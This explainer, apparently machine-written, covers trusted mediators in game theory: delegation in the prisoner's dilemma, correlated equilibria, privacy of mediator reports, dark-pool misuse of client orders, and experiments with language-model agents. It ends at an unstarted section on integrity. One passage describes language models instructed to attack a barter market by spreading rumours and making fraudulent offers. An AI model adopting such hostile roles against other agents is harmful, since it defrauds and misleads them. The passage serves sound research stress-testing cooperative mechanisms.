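# Limits of trusted mediators as commitment devices: privacy, integrity and manipulation

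## How a mediator lets self-interested agents cooperate

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that collects messages from a group of agents. It then follows a rule it announced in advance, either to recommend actions to the agents or to act for those who let it decide for them. Brokers, escrow agents and network routers all do versions of this. Mediators are most interesting when every agent would gain from cooperation but none can count on the others. A mediator can then serve as a commitment device, which is anything that binds an agent to a future action, or to a rule for choosing one, in a way others can rely on.

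*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from traffic of why agents want a commitment device. A car needs to cross several busy lanes, and the car beside it may make room only if the first car commits to moving along and not staying in the lane. If the first car cannot make that commitment, the other car may never make room.

Agents who use a mediator no longer need to trust each other, but they do need to trust the mediator with their decisions and sometimes with their secrets. The mediator might leak what it learns, break its own rule or take a bribe, and the agents might lie to it. The classical results assume that none of this happens. They are still the place to start, because they show what agents can gain by trusting a mediator.

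### Delegation in the prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, and if the other player defects, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by one unit either way, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs.

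Now add a mediator with the following rule. If both players delegate to it, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that one. Both players can still ignore it and choose for themselves. The game then has three options per player (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Cooperate directly | Defect directly | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate directly** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
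| **Defect directly** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

For the row player, delegating to the mediator is never worse than the best direct action, and it is strictly better when the other player also delegates. If the other player cooperates directly, the mediator defects for row, who gets 3, the same as from defecting directly. If the other player defects directly, the mediator again defects for row, who gets 1, the most row could get. If the other player delegates, row gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting directly and 0 by cooperating directly.

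Cooperation depends mostly on what the mediator does when only one agent delegates. If it cooperated on behalf of any agent that delegated, delegating would be equivalent to cooperating, and an agent that defected directly would get a payoff of 3 against a delegator. Because the mediator cooperates only when both agents delegate, neither can exploit its cooperation by defecting directly.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the larger game. A player who is sure that the other will defect directly gets 1 from either delegating or defecting, and so has no reason to switch. But the equilibrium is weak, because a player also loses nothing by switching to delegation, and once one player has switched, the other gains 1 by doing the same.

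### What counts as a mediator

In *Strong Mediated Equilibrium*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable entity that can ask agents for the right to play on their behalf and then responds to their messages according to a rule fixed beforehand. It cannot enforce behaviour, because any agent may play the game directly. Its influence therefore comes entirely from agents' belief that it will do what it announced.

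Formally, a mediator consists of a set of messages that each agent may send, plus a joint strategy *c*<sub>C</sub> for every group C of agents who might send one. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, single out the "minimal" mediator, where the only possible message is "act for me". The prisoner's dilemma needs nothing more than that. A mediated equilibrium is a state in which every agent does best by delegating, given that all the others delegate. Writing N for the set of all agents, the condition is that for every agent *i* and every action *b* that *i* could take directly,

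$$u_i(c_N) \ge u_i(b, c_{N \setminus \{i\}}).$$

The left side is what *i* gets when everyone delegates. The right side is what *i* gets if it refuses to delegate, which depends on how the mediator plays for the agents who still do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the left side is 2 and the right side is at most 1.

Pairs of players cannot improve on this equilibrium either, since no cell of the table gives both of them more than 2. Stability against groups was in fact the original motive for the theory. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), reports a curious general result for symmetric games with *n* players: if *k*! divides *n*, some mediator reaches the highest total payoff in such a way that no group of *k* or fewer can profitably leave. Israel's parliament has 120 members, and 120 is 5!, so in principle it could have a mediator proof against any five of them. (Its members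 cannot in fact hand over their votes.)

In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can punish a player who stays out without hurting the lone delegator, because defecting is what the delegator would have wanted anyway. This is not true of games in general. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, give the example of a restaurant booking platform. If one diner refuses to let the platform choose, a punishing mediator sends all its clients to that diner's restaurant. The diner probably loses the table, but most of the clients also fail to get one. When McAleer and colleagues simulated learning agents in randomly generated games, the punishing mediator did worse as the number of players or actions grew, and in games with many actions very few agents delegated to it.

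Each player submits an intended action to the Pareto mediator and can delegate by giving it permission to change that action. The mediator makes changes only if at least two players delegate and no delegator ends up worse off than under the submitted actions. If two players both submit "defect, but you may change it", the mediator has them both cooperate. With two players, delegating is never worse than acting directly, but this guarantee can fail with three or more. The Pareto mediator also has to see what the non-delegators are doing, while the simple mediator only had to know who had delegated. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Routing Mediators* (2007) classifies mediators by the information they have, and their power varies with that information.

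### Recommenders, contracts and designers

People use the word "mediator" for several other arrangements, and these ask for different kinds of trust.

The mildest only gives advice. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, review the theory of such recommenders, which began with Robert Aumann in 1974. The mediator draws a combination of actions at random, tells each player only their own part, and leaves them to act. If each player, on seeing their own part, does best to obey, the rule for drawing is a correlated equilibrium. One of Aumann's examples has these payoffs:

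| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Centre** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The mediator picks top-left, top-right or bottom-left with equal probability. A row player who hears "bottom" knows that the column player has heard "left", so bottom is the best reply, with a payoff of 7. A row player who hears "top" knows only that the column player is equally likely to have heard "left" or "right". Top then gives an average payoff of 4, compared with 3.5 for bottom and 1.5 for centre, so the row player obeys. The game is symmetric, so the column player obeys for the same reasons. Each player averages 5, compared with about 4.67 in the best Nash equilibrium without the mediator.

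People in laboratories seem to follow a mediator's advice more often when it is in their interest. Forges and Ray cite an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich, who had subjects play Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. The subjects followed about 75% of recommendations when obeying was an equilibrium and 53% when it wasn't.

Advice is useless in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting yields one unit more, whatever the mediator recommends and whatever a player infers from it. Binding the players to the recommendation doesn't help either. Forges and Ray describe a scheme, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players commit to the mediator's draw before seeing it. In one of their three-action games, this raises each player's payoff from 3 to 4. But if someone declines, the device keeps playing for the others as before, and when every player has only two actions,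 such schemes achieve nothing beyond ordinary correlated equilibrium. To produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator has to treat a client's partner differently depending on whether that partner has also signed up.

Other mediators collect information. In a communication equilibrium, which Forges and Roger Myerson introduced in 1986, agents first report what they privately know, and the mediator bases its recommendations on all the reports. Reporting truthfully and then obeying must be each agent's best strategy. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which a treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability, and digging takes two people. One player knows whether it is in the first place, and the other knows whether it is in the second. If they cannot communicate, they can meet at the right place at most two times in three.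 A mediator who receives both reports can send them there every time, because a treasure that is in neither of the first two places must be in the third. These players have no reason to lie because they want the same thing. Where interests conflict, the mediator's rule for making recommendations has to give agents a reason to be honest, and the mediator ends up holding information that each agent would rather keep from the others.

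A contract changes the players' payoffs but not their available actions. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that a lone defector pays the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1, and cooperating against a defector yields 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect. The contract requires something the players can transfer and someone to enforce the payment. A third party can also promise payments out of its own pocket, and sometimes the promise alone is enough. However, Tennenholtz shows that the outcomes it can bring about without ever paying are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. Mutual cooperation isn't one of them, so the third party would have to pay each cooperating player at least 1.

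The designer at the far end replaces the game altogether, as an auctioneer does when the auction is the only way to get the painting. A designer can bring about outcomes that a mediator can't, but the agents can no longer opt out. McAleer and colleagues tested the value of being able to opt out in a restaurant simulation where the platform had only a rough estimate of diners' tastes. When the estimate was bad, agents stopped delegating and welfare fell back towards the level without any mediator, whereas a central planner with the same bad estimate would have done worse.

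### How far commitment can go

Kalai and colleagues' commitment folk theorem extends beyond the prisoner's dilemma to every two-player game with finitely many actions. It uses conditional commitment devices, each of which chooses its owner's action in response to the device the other player has picked. For any such game, there is a set of voluntary devices whose equilibria reach every average payoff the game can produce, provided each player gets at least what they could secure against an opponent trying to minimize their payoff. "Voluntary" means that a player can always choose an action without using a device, and that the other player's device cannot react to which action they choose.

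Their example for the prisoner's dilemma is a divorce. Each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring the flexible lawyer gives the same payoffs as delegating in the table above. So two agents who recognise each other can do a mediator's job between them. Tennenholtz had already shown this in 2004 with programs that read each other's code.

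Commitment devices could contradict each other if they responded to each other's final actions. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Having each device respond to the other party's device instead avoids the contradiction, as long as every pair of devices produces a definite result.

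In the two-player proof, each player submits a proposed joint plan, which may involve a lottery over outcomes, along with a number between 0 and 1 and a fallback action. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to run the lottery. A player who picks a number uniformly at random makes that fractional part uniform whatever the other player submits, so neither can rig the draw. If the plans differ, both fallback actions take effect. Each player has chosen a fallback that limits the other's payoff as much as possible, so anyone who departs from the agreed plan gets no more than that limit. The argument extends to more players if those punishing a deviator can coordinate.

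In the prisoner's dilemma, the floor is 1 for each player. Fair cooperation at (2, 2) meets it, but so does a lottery that pays one player 1 and the other 2.5. The theorem doesn't favor either outcome, so whoever proposes the rules has wide latitude to choose between them. Kalai and colleagues concede that their devices are mathematical constructs that may have no natural counterpart. They leave open where real devices would come from and whether the players could build them without an outsider.

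### Mediators among AI agents

Before 2026, most experiments with mediators and artificial agents used reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Ivanov and colleagues extended the classical model by training the mediator too. It learned how to play for its clients while the agents learned whether to use it. A mediator trained only to maximise total welfare sometimes attracted no clients, either because maximising the total was bad for some agents or because some preferred to exploit others who had delegated. Ivanov and colleagues fixed this by adding constraints that made delegating worthwhile for each agent. They also found that the mediator had more power when agents had to sign up for several steps at a time.

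Language models make a different experiment possible because they can read a mediator's rule, argue about it and write their own. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to try it. It used six players: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without extended reasoning. The models were told to maximise their own points and played four social dilemmas in every combination. The games were the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers repeatedly have reason to undercut each other.

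In the mediation condition, each model designed a mediator. All the players then voted on the designs and played the game with the winning mediator available. Tewolde and colleagues compared this with contracts that the models proposed and voted on in the same way, with repeated play against one partner, and with a reputation system in which partners changed every round but could see past behaviour. They put all results on a scale where 0 is what the players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

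| Arrangement | All six players equally common | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation (two versions) | 0.23 and 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column is calculated from the recorded payoffs. The calculation starts with equal shares of each model and repeatedly increases the share of those that earn more, as if users kept switching to better-performing agents. Without a mechanism, this makes results slightly worse because the few cooperative players die out. With mediation, it removes the players who fail to delegate.

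Those players account for most of the gap between 0.70 and 1. Both versions of Gemini and Claude scored about 0.86 under mediation, while GPT-4o scored 0.24. In some transcripts GPT-4o worked out that delegating was its best option and then randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable". Mediator design was less of an obstacle, since between 80% and 89% of the proposed mediators in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game made universal delegation an equilibrium. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Contracts did better in the mixed population mainly because the weaker models accepted winning contracts more consistently than they delegated. That advantage should shrink with stronger models, as the right-hand column suggests.

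In theory there should have been no such differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can each sustain any outcome that all players prefer to a Nash equilibrium. But universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four, so the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. The experiment gives some idea of how easily agents come to cooperate.

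The mediator in CoopEval was the experimenters' software, which applied the winning rule exactly, had no interests of its own, and always had correct information about who had delegated. The 0.70 therefore measures how well language models use a perfect mediator.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested mediation in a barter market. Eighteen agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. When both sides delegated a trade, the mediator carried it out, so neither could cheat. Over 200 rounds, as a growing number of programmed cheats joined the market, honest agents accumulated 1,556 units of utility under mediation, compared with 1,209 with communication alone and 1,130 with contracts.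 Contracts did badly because of the effort they required. Agents completed 2,717 trades under them, compared with 12,563 with no mechanism.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the ranking is tentative. They then replaced the programmed cheats with language models given six successive sets of hostile instructions. The most effective set cut honest agents' utility by 13.3%, but the first set raised it by 14%. Ng and Shen attributed the rise to extra trading, but with single runs it could as easily be noise, in which case much of the 13.3% drop could be too. The attackers spread rumours among the traders and made fraudulent offers, but none attacked the mediator, which was part of the simulation engine.

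### What the arrangement assumes

All of these results assume that the mediator keeps what it learns secret, follows its announced rule, and has no stake in the outcome, and that the messages it receives are true and come from distinct parties. The small games above are enough to show how much each assumption matters.

Secrecy matters less in some games than in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who learns that the other has delegated still does best to delegate, but in Aumann's game a single leak can make a player deviate. Suppose the draw is top-left and the row player learns that the column player was told "left". Row then switches to bottom, which raises row's payoff from 6 to 7 and lowers column's from 6 to 2.

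Suppose the mediator sometimes breaks its rule by cooperating for one player and defecting for the other when both delegate. If it always cooperates for the same player when it does this, and does it with probability *p*, that player's expected payoff from delegating is 2 − 2*p*, compared with 1 from defecting directly. A player who knew *p* would leave only once it passed one half, so a mediator can break its rule fairly often without losing its clients.

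The player who benefits from the same betrayal gets 3 instead of 2, and so would pay the mediator up to 1 for it. A mediator can be relied on to refuse only if it is indifferent to money or bound in some other way.

The last assumption, which Ivanov and colleagues make explicit in their model, is that an agent can decline to delegate but cannot pretend to delegate and then act for itself. If it could, the mediator would count two delegators and cooperate on behalf of the honest one, while the impostor defected. The honest agent would get 0 and the impostor 3. One party posing as two agents could do the same by delegating under one name and defecting under the other.

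## Privacy: what the mediator learns, reveals and can use

A mediator that bases its recommendations on agents' reports has to hold those reports, which often contain what the agents are hiding from one another. Privacy in the strict sense means that no one, including the mediator, learns or uses more about an agent than the agreed outcome requires. It can fail in three ways. Exposure arises from holding a secret at all, since anyone with access to the mediator's records can read it. Inference happens when other agents work out a secret from their own recommendations or from the outcome. Misuse happens when the mediator acts on a secret for its own profit or for a favoured client. These problems need largely different remedies, because restricting access to the records doesn't prevent inference, and making the recommendations less precise doesn't stop the mediator from misusing what it knows.

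### What a recommendation gives away

Two drivers, Anna and Ben, use the same route-planning service. Anna can get to work by a bridge or a tunnel. The tunnel always takes 15 minutes. The bridge takes 10 minutes, or 20 if Ben is also on it. Ben is driving either to a clinic, which he can reach only by the bridge, or to his office, which he can reach only by the tunnel. He would rather Anna didn't know which, and she considers the two equally likely. Without advice, she averages 15 minutes by either route.

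Ben tells the service his destination, and the service never discloses it. It sends Anna through the tunnel when Ben is on the bridge and over the bridge when he isn't. Anna's best choice is to follow this advice, which cuts her average trip to 12.5 minutes. But mediators announce their rules in advance, so when the service sends her through the tunnel, she can infer that Ben is on the bridge and therefore going to the clinic. Guarding Ben's report more carefully wouldn't prevent this, because Anna learns his destination from the advice she receives.

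The service could add noise to its advice, for example by giving Anna the right recommendation with probability 3/4 and the wrong one with probability 1/4. "Take the tunnel" would then leave her 75% sure about the clinic. She would still do best to follow the advice, but her trips would average 13.75 minutes, so she would lose half of the time she was saving.

Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, measures this kind of blurring. Let *M* be the mediator's randomised rule, *t<sub>i</sub>* the report of agent *i*, and *t*<sub>−*i*</sub> the reports of everyone else. The rule is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every agent, every alternative report *t<sub>i</sub>*′ (including no report at all), every combination of other reports and every set *S* of possible outputs,

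$$\Pr[M(t_i, t_{-i}) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(t_i', t_{-i}) \in S] + \delta.$$

When ε and δ are close to zero, the output looks much the same whatever agent *i* reports, so it reveals little about *i*. Suppose for now that Anna's advice is the only output. She hears "tunnel" with probability 3/4 if Ben is going to the clinic and 1/4 if he isn't. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. An ε of 0.1 would give much more privacy, but the service would be right only 52.5% of the time and save Anna seven or eight seconds.

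The service also gives Ben directions, and here the definition asks for too much. It would require Ben's own route to be almost independent of where he is going. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, therefore proposed joint differential privacy, which applies the same inequality only to the recommendations that the *other* agents receive:

$$\Pr[M(t_i, t_{-i})_{-i} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(t_i', t_{-i})_{-i} \in S] + \delta.$$

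Ben's directions can now depend on his destination as much as they need to. The guarantee holds even if all the other agents pool their recommendations, provided he keeps his own to himself. It doesn't cover what they can see for themselves, so if Anna sees Ben's car on the bridge, she still knows where he is going.

### How privacy can make honesty pay

Kearns and colleagues wanted joint differential privacy both for secrecy and to build a mediator that agents would want to use even though it could only give advice, not make payments or enforce anything. The obvious design collects every agent's type (the private information that determines their payoffs), computes an equilibrium of the resulting game and tells each agent their part in it. Once everyone has reported, obeying is each agent's best choice, but an agent may do better by not reporting, because a missing report can change which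 equilibrium the mediator picks.

Kearns and colleagues illustrate this with a crowd choosing between the beach and the mountains. Everyone likes company, so everyone going to the beach is an equilibrium, and so is everyone going to the mountains. Someone who prefers the mountains gets 10 if everyone goes there and 5 if everyone goes to the beach. Suppose the mediator follows an odd rule and sends everyone to the beach when beach lovers are a minority of those reporting, and to the mountains otherwise. With 501 mountain lovers and 500 beach lovers, everyone goes to the beach. If one mountain lover withholds their report, the count is tied, everyone goes to the mountains and the defector's payoff doubles. A single report can therefore change where everyone goes, even though one person's choice of destination hardly affects the others.

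Joint differential privacy rules this out, because no single report can do much to other people's recommendations. The proof is short. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the mediator's recommendations form an approximate correlated equilibrium, in which no one can gain more than α by disobeying. Compare an agent who opts in and obeys with one who opts out and takes some action *b*:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{opt in and obey}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[b \mid \text{others advised with } i \text{ in}] - \alpha \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[b \mid \text{others advised with } i \text{ out}] - \varepsilon - \delta - \alpha.$$

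The first inequality is the equilibrium condition that, with the others' recommendations fixed, playing *b* gains an agent at most α over obeying. The second uses privacy, which limits how much the others' recommendations can shift when agent *i* opts out. The shift changes the expected payoff from *b* by at most a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup> and an extra δ. Since no payoff exceeds 1, the change is at most ε + δ. If α is 0.03, ε is 0.05 and δ is negligible, no agent can gain more than 0.08 by staying out.

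This 2012 theorem covers whether agents opt in and obey the mediator. It assumes that the mediator can check the type of anyone who opts in, as an organ-matching service can test blood groups, so it doesn't show that agents would report truthfully if they could lie. In *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015), Kearns, Pai and colleagues studied the harder case where agents can lie, and found that a private correlated equilibrium isn't enough to ensure truthful reporting.

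The counterexample has two players. Player 1 is indifferent between the beach and the mountains. Player 2 gets ½ for going to the beach, plus 1 for meeting player 1 if sociable, or plus 1 for avoiding player 1 if unsociable. The mediator tosses a coin to decide where to send player 1. It tells a sociable player 2 to go to the beach, for an average payoff of 1, and tells an unsociable one to go wherever player 1 isn't. A sociable player 2 does better by claiming to be unsociable, because the recommendation then reveals where player 1 is going. By doing the opposite of what the mediator recommends, player 2 always meets player 1 and averages 1.25. Joint differential privacy still holds perfectly, with ε equal to zero, because player 1's recommendation never depends on player 2's report.

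The problem disappears if the mediator computes an approximate Nash equilibrium instead. An honest agent's recommended action is then already close to the best reply to what the others actually do, so the agent has nothing more to learn from a different recommendation. A lie can help only by changing the others' actions, and privacy limits how much it can change them. Reporting truthfully and then obeying is therefore nearly optimal, whatever the agents' types.

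Kearns and colleagues built a mediator of this kind for large congestion games, in which each agent's outcome depends on how many others use the same roads or facilities. It simulates drivers who keep switching to quicker routes, but shows each simulated driver only a noisy count of the cars on each road. After a driver switches, many others have to move before that driver would gain much by switching again. One driver's report therefore affects the counts only a limited number of times, and moderate noise can hide those effects. Kearns and colleagues left open whether such a mediator exists for every large game.

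The result depends on the game being large. In a large game, by definition, one agent's action changes any other agent's payoff by only a small amount, typically around 1/*n* with *n* agents. With *k* actions per agent and verified types, the 2015 bound on what an agent can gain by deviating is roughly √*k* / *n*<sup>1/4</sup>, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is about 0.14 with two actions and 10,000 agents, and halving it takes sixteen times as many agents. With two actions and only two agents it is about 1.2, which exceeds the whole range of payoffs, so the bound guarantees nothing.

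In another two-player example from the same work, player 1 gains by lying to the mediator. Player 1 gets 1 for going to the place they prefer but loses some of that, say 0.4, if player 2 is there too. Player 2 wants to be wherever player 1 is. A mediator that serves both players will send player 2 to the place player 1 names, so an honest player 1 gets 0.6. If player 1 names the wrong place, player 2 goes there, and player 1 goes to the preferred place alone and gets 1. The mediator can remove this incentive to lie only by making player 2's recommendation nearly independent of player 1's report, which makes it useless to player 2. Anna's service had the same difficulty. On a road with 1,000 cars, however, adding noise that averages 10 cars gives a single count an ε of 0.1 and distorts it by only 1%.

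None of this restrains the mediator, which reads every report in full and adds noise only to what it sends out. Kearns and colleagues observe that even agents who regard their type as sensitive have almost no reason to stay away, but this is true only if they are worried just about the other agents. An operator who sold copies of every report would still satisfy the definition, as long as the recommendations stayed noisy.

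### Asking for less

An agent who distrusts the mediator would rather it never received the information. Haupt and Hitzig (2021), in *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, study how little a mediator can ask for and still reach the right outcome. In their model, the mediator asks one agent at a time yes-or-no questions until it can determine the outcome. The procedure is contextually private if it distinguishes between two possible types of an agent only when they would lead to different outcomes, holding everyone else's type fixed.

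Suppose two people each want one of two objects, A or B. If they want different objects, each gets the one they want. If both want A, person 1 gets it, and if both want B, person 2 gets it. The mediator first asks person 1, "Do you want A?" If the answer is yes, it can stop, because person 1 gets A whatever person 2 wants. If the answer is no, it has to ask person 2. If person 2 also wants B, person 1 gets A after revealing a preference for B, and would have got A without revealing it. Changing the order of the questions only changes whose answer is unnecessary. A rule that lets person 1 choose is contextually private, because person 2 gets what is left and never has to answer, but it is somewhat less fair.

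Auctions have a similar conflict. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do. Suppose one bidder values a painting at 10 and two others each value it at 4 or 6. The price is 4 if both of them value it at 4, and 6 otherwise. The auctioneer has to ask one of them first whether they would bid 6. If that bidder says no and the other then says yes, the auctioneer has learned the first bidder's answer even though the price would have been 6 either way. Haupt and Hitzig prove that no sequence of such questions avoids this.

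The first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid, has a contextually private form. The auctioneer starts at a high price and lowers it until someone accepts. The losers reveal only that they weren't willing to pay more than the winner, which the auctioneer needed to know. But bidders in a first-price auction have to bid below their true values and guess how far below theirs the others will bid. In a second-price auction they can safely bid their true values, but the auctioneer learns more than it needs to.

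The second-price auction can protect bidders' privacy if the auctioneer is able to ask how many bidders would pay more than a given price without learning which ones. Someone or something other than the auctioneer must then count the answers. Haupt and Hitzig acknowledge that cryptography could do this and more, but they prefer plain questions because people can tell what a questioner has learned about them by remembering their own answers. People may not believe that cryptography protects them, even when it does. In a survey they cite, only 61% of WhatsApp's users believed the company's claim that their messages were end-to-end encrypted.

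Contextual privacy is a strict criterion. Haupt and Hitzig show that no stable rule for matching students to schools satisfies it when the mediator questions participants one at a time. The criterion also covers only what the mediator collects, not how it uses that information. They quote a lawsuit in which Texas and other states alleged that Google used advertisers' past bids to set personal minimum prices for them in later auctions. A contextually private auction would have given Google less of that information, but Google would still have had the winning bids, which are useful for the same purpose.

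### Misuse in dark pools

The best-documented cases of mediators using their clients' secrets come from share trading. An investor who wants to buy a million shares has reason to hide it, because the price tends to rise once others know. Dark pools are private trading venues that match buyers with sellers without displaying their orders. The operator is a mediator in the sense used here, and it sees the orders that its clients are hiding from the market.

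The brokerage ITG ran a dark pool called POSIT. It advertised itself as "agency-only", meaning that it traded only for clients, and told POSIT's users that it kept their orders and identities confidential. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2015), found that from April 2010 to July 2011 ITG also ran a secret trading desk, Project Omega. Until December 2010 the desk had a live feed of orders from ITG's broker-dealer clients, which showed who the client was, which stock they wanted to trade, whether they were buying or selling, and how much.

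The SEC's order gives an example of how the desk made money. In the example, others will pay at most $10.00 for a stock and sell it for at least $10.02. Omega sees that a client wants to buy. It buys shares for $10.00 on a public market, waits for ITG's software to route the client's order to POSIT, and sells the client the shares there for $10.02. This worked only if the client's order was set to accept the full $10.02, and Omega's staff got colleagues to confirm that it was. When some trades went through at the midpoint, which would be $10.01 here, the executive in charge told his team to find out why. Clients had no obvious way to notice, since $10.02 was the market price.

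ITG had rules against this. Its compliance department wrote in April 2010 that Omega would have no access to information about orders in POSIT. But the executive who ran Omega also managed POSIT, and he misled the department about his strategies. The department learned the truth in December, after the chief executive asked for information about the project for a board presentation. ITG never told the clients. It suspended the desk for less than two weeks, then let it resume without the live feeds, though the desk could still identify clients.

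Omega traded about 1.3 billion shares, 262 million of them with POSIT's users, and took in $2,081,304, which is less than a fifth of a cent per share. ITG admitted the facts, gave up that revenue with interest and paid a penalty of $18 million. If all the revenue had been profit, the scheme would have been profitable on average if the chance of getting caught was below about one in ten. This estimate leaves out the damage to ITG's reputation, which the firm was worried about, but it suggests that even a penalty nearly nine times the revenue deters only if detection is reasonably likely.

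The same firm also sent out data from which traders could infer unfilled orders. From 2010 to 2015, ITG distributed daily lists of the 100 stocks with the most orders submitted to POSIT and the 100 with the most orders executed, according to the SEC (2018). The lists named no clients, but a stock that ranked high for orders and low for trades probably had someone still waiting to buy or sell it. ITG told some high-frequency trading firms that they could use the lists to look for such unmet demand. ITG paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

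The case against Barclays over its dark pool, LX, is often mentioned alongside ITG's but has less to do with privacy. BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Barclays and Credit Suisse SEC Dark Pools Settlement* (2016) reprints the summary of the regulator's order. Barclays had promised to police LX continuously for predatory traders and to let clients avoid the most aggressive ones. It did not police the pool as promised, and it moved some aggressive traders, including its own market-making desk, into the least aggressive category, where clients who had tried to avoid them traded with them anyway. The order's only finding on confidentiality was that staff with no role in running LX could read clients' trading data if they knew the right computer language. It did not find that anyone had exploited the data. Barclays admitted wrongdoing and paid $35 million each to the SEC and the New York Attorney General.

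The Credit Suisse case, which settled on the same day for $84.3 million in total, is closer to misuse for a favoured client. The SEC's *Barclays, Credit Suisse Charged With Dark Pool Violations* (2016) describes a technology called Crosslink that alerted two high-frequency trading firms to orders the bank's customers had submitted. The bank also sent confidential order information from its dark pool to its other systems without telling all the pool's users. It neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

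Neither formal definition above would have stopped Omega. Joint differential privacy restricts what a mediator reveals to its other clients, and Omega was part of the mediator. Contextual privacy would have helped only a little, since ITG's software needed an order's stock, direction and size to execute it. Limiting access within the firm might have helped more. At least 140 ITG employees, including three interns, could see confidential trading information from POSIT.

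In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) expect the same temptation wherever software agents submit their strategies to a mediator. The mediator can simulate an agent's strategy any number of times and pick its own best response before the agent acts, as the computers that order blockchain transactions already do. Human traders keep their reasoning to themselves, but a software agent that hands over its code or learned parameters reveals how it would respond to offers no one has made yet.

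### A confidential language model

A mediator can also reduce the harm by asking for secrets after they have lost most of their value. A buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch will hide the deadline while negotiating the price, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the two have a binding deal, revealing the deadline can't raise the price and might get the buyer a faster transfer. The negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985 that a neutral third party step in at this point and look for a better deal, which would replace the first one only if both sides agreed.

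Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested the idea with a language model as the third party. The legal literature they draw on defines an information fiduciary as someone who receives a person's secrets under legal or technical constraints against using them to that person's detriment. At Stanford, they had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In the treated pairs, after the buyer and seller reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each of them privately for three minutes. A second agent then read both interviews and drafted a replacement deal.

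Both sides accepted the replacement in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). Treated participants rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the control group. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and added terms on matters such as payment and the transfer of the domain. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed, which the control group did not receive, or from the instructions, which told treated participants that the system would look for "win-win" improvements.

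The experiment shows that people will use a confidential intermediary and like the results, but it did not test whether the intermediary kept their secrets. The agent that wrote the proposals had read both interviews, and because there are only two parties, a buyer who sees an unfamiliar term can guess that the seller asked for it. Since 70 of the 75 proposals dealt with closing dates or payment, the presence of such a clause reveals little, but a specific date might reveal a good deal. To test for leakage, researchers could give one side a secret and pay the other to guess it, with and without seeing the proposal.

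The experiment also did not test misuse. The model had nothing to gain from the information it received, and Yang and Nyarko note that their intermediary serves two individuals in a single transaction and does not monetise their information. The secrets came from a role-play script, and the stakes were low because each participant could earn a bonus of at most $3 and partners did not compete for it. Waiting until the price is fixed to reveal information also protects people only within that deal. A seller who learns that a buyer is always in a hurry can use this the next time they negotiate, and a commercial operator that ran thousands of these interviews would know it about many buyers.

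## Integrity: breaking the rules without being caught

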